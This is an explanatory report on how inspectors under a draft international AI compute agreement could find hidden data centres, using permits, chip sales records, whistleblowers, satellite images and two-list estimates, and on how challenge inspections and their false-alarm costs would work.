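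Building permits can give inspectors an exact address. Data centres usually also need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include the owner's name, the number and size of the generators, and drawings of the site. But the name may not reveal who is behind the project. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* reports that US developers often use obscure holding companies for as long as possible, such as Wildcat LLC for a Meta project. Permit records also vary from place to place, and a government can keep the paperwork for its own secret site out of public files.

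Inspectors can use sales records to look for undeclared sites as well as to check declared ones, by searching for chip buyers that have no registered hall. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the agreement, expect that even secret government projects will have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Such searches work less well for chips that several companies have resold, as the Megaspeed investigation showed.

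### Whistleblowers and other people who know

Every data centre needs builders, electricians, cooling technicians and engineers, and any of them might tell the authorities about an unregistered site. Whistleblowers are especially valuable for finding small sites, because one person can report a cluster in a building that looks like an ordinary office. They may also know what the chips are being used for, which aerial photographs can't show.

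The more people know about a secret site, the more likely it is that at least one of them will report it. If each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year is 87 percent with 100 people and 18 percent with ten. A government could lower these chances by choosing loyal staff, or by telling most of the workers that the site is legal.

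The draft agreement would protect whistleblowers and help them get asylum, since their own government might punish them. One precedent is a 1949 US law that allowed up to a hundred defectors a year to settle there with their families if they were useful to national security or intelligence. Scher and colleagues also consider paying whistleblowers, but warn that governments may see this as paying their citizens to betray them.

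Baker and colleagues add staff interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies. Interviews are fairly simple to arrange, but they fail if staff lie convincingly. An intelligence agency can work without the other state's permission, though other governments may find its reports hard to check.

### Can these methods find small clusters?

Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden chips is the part of a treaty most likely to fail as smaller clusters become dangerous. Scher and colleagues sound more confident, since their schedule gives authorities a hundred days to find all clusters above 100 H100-equivalents.

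The sources hardly disagree about satellites. Scher and colleagues rate them as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 or more chips and only somewhat useful at 1,000, and do not rate them for smaller clusters. For small clusters, they rely on sales records, inspections and information from people. They rate whistleblowers as very useful for international checks even on clusters of 16 chips, partly because they assume that governments would sign an international agreement only if many people were already afraid of advanced AI. In that case, more employees might be willing to report a secret project.

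Baker and colleagues express more limited optimism. They think states could build six largely independent sets of checks. Three of these would use whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, with satellite images as a supplement. But they consider only violations that use thousands of chips for several months, and they say it is unclear how well the methods that rely on people would work.

The pessimistic view seems better supported for clusters below 1,000. The limit for satellites comes from a small test on real sites, while the high ratings for whistleblowers are judgements about how people would behave under a treaty that doesn't exist. But governments may not need to find every small cluster. If they tracked all new chips from the factory, the hidden stock could not grow, and they would have to find it only once.

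### Estimating what two lists both miss

An inspectorate can estimate how many sites it has missed by comparing two independently compiled lists of sites. Biologists use this method to count fish. They mark some, release them, catch a second batch, and see how many are marked.

In this invented example, a registry has 180 data centres. Analysts who have not seen the registry find 100 data centres in satellite images, and 90 of those turn out to be registered. The registry therefore contains 90 percent of the sites in the images. If it also contains 90 percent of all other sites, then 180 is 90 percent of the total:

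estimated total = registered sites × sites in images / sites on both lists = 180 × 100 / 90 = 200

| | In satellite images | Not in images | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Not registered | 10 | 10 (estimate) | 20 (estimate) |
| Total | 100 | 100 (estimate) | 200 (estimate) |

The two lists together contain 190 different sites, so about ten are on neither. With lists this long, the estimated total could easily be nine sites too high or too low by chance alone.

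#### Why the true number is probably higher

The method assumes that a site's absence from one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. An operator that wants to hide will break this assumption by both staying out of the registry and making its building hard to recognise from above.

Suppose satellite images show half of the registered sites, as in the table, but only one in five of the unregistered ones. The analysts would still find ten unregistered sites, but another 40 would be on neither list. The inspectorate would have the same counts (180, 100 and 90) and would still calculate a total of 200, although the true total was 230. An unregistered site that images could not show would not affect the calculation.

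Size causes a similar problem even if nobody is hiding anything. Large sites are more likely to be on both lists, so the lists overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate comes out too low. Inspectors can reduce this error by making a separate estimate for each size range. If all 100 sites in the images are above 10 megawatts, the result applies only to sites that large, not to smaller clusters such as those in shipping containers.

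Some mistakes make the estimate too high instead. If staff failed to notice that ten sites appeared on both lists under different names, they would count only 80 matches and calculate a total of 225. They would also overestimate the total if the analysts had deliberately searched for unregistered sites.

A third list, perhaps from electricity companies, would help test the method. If satellite images showed half of the registered sites on the electricity list but only a fifth of the unregistered ones, the inspectorate would know that the two original lists were not independent. The new estimate could still be too low because of sites missing from all three lists, so it is safest to treat it as a minimum.

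### From a lead to a challenge inspection

The estimate shows roughly how many sites are missing but not where they are. The inspectorate has addresses for the ten unregistered sites in the images, so it can start with easy checks there. It can ask each owner for an explanation, look at newer images, and ask the electricity company how much power each building uses. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear evidence in steps, starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, and then a temporary shutdown or partial penalties.

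If the suspicion remains, the next step is a challenge inspection. Under the draft agreement, any member state can request one in another member's territory. The Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, decides whether to approve the request. The Council can also act on reports from the agreement's own analysts, and it can ask for more information before it decides.

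All members of the Council have to agree to an inspection, so the United States could block one in Texas and China could block one in Inner Mongolia, even though these are the two countries that would most want to check each other. A refusal would look suspicious, and each government could still use its own intelligence agencies, but neither could insist on sending inspectors.

The draft takes the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses its approval rule. Under the Convention, an inspection requested by a member state goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. This prevents a single state from blocking an inspection, although no government appears ever to have requested one. Negotiators of a compute agreement could copy the rule, but they would first need a larger Council, because a three-quarters vote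 on a two-member Council requires both members.

Once the Council approves a visit, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials from a member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Removing racks of servers would therefore be hard, though an operator could still delete files. The host and the state that requested the visit must both approve the inspectors, who may pass on only information relevant to the agreement.

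#### The cost of a false alarm

The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, and mistaken visits count towards that limit. If inspectors chose 20 buildings at random from the 1,050 that the image program flagged, they would find about one undeclared data centre a year.

Inspectors would do much better with a second, independent source. Suppose electricity records also look suspicious for 80 percent of the real data centres but for only 5 percent of the buildings flagged by mistake. Keeping only the buildings that both sources flag would leave 40 real sites and about 50 false alarms, so 20 visits would now find about nine data centres. But the ten real sites with ordinary electricity records would drop off the list.

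A mistaken visit also wastes the owner's time and may expose trade secrets. If the building belongs to the armed forces, the host government may suspect that the other side wanted to see it for reasons unrelated to AI. If the lead came from one of only ten employees who knew about the site, a visit soon afterwards could help the operator work out who had talked, whether or not the inspectors found anything.

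Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council can consider making a state pay for an inspection if that state abused its right to request one. A compute agreement could include a similar penalty, but it should apply only to requests made in bad faith. If states also had to pay for honest mistakes, they might wait to report a suspicion until they were nearly certain, and by then a sixty-day training run could be over.
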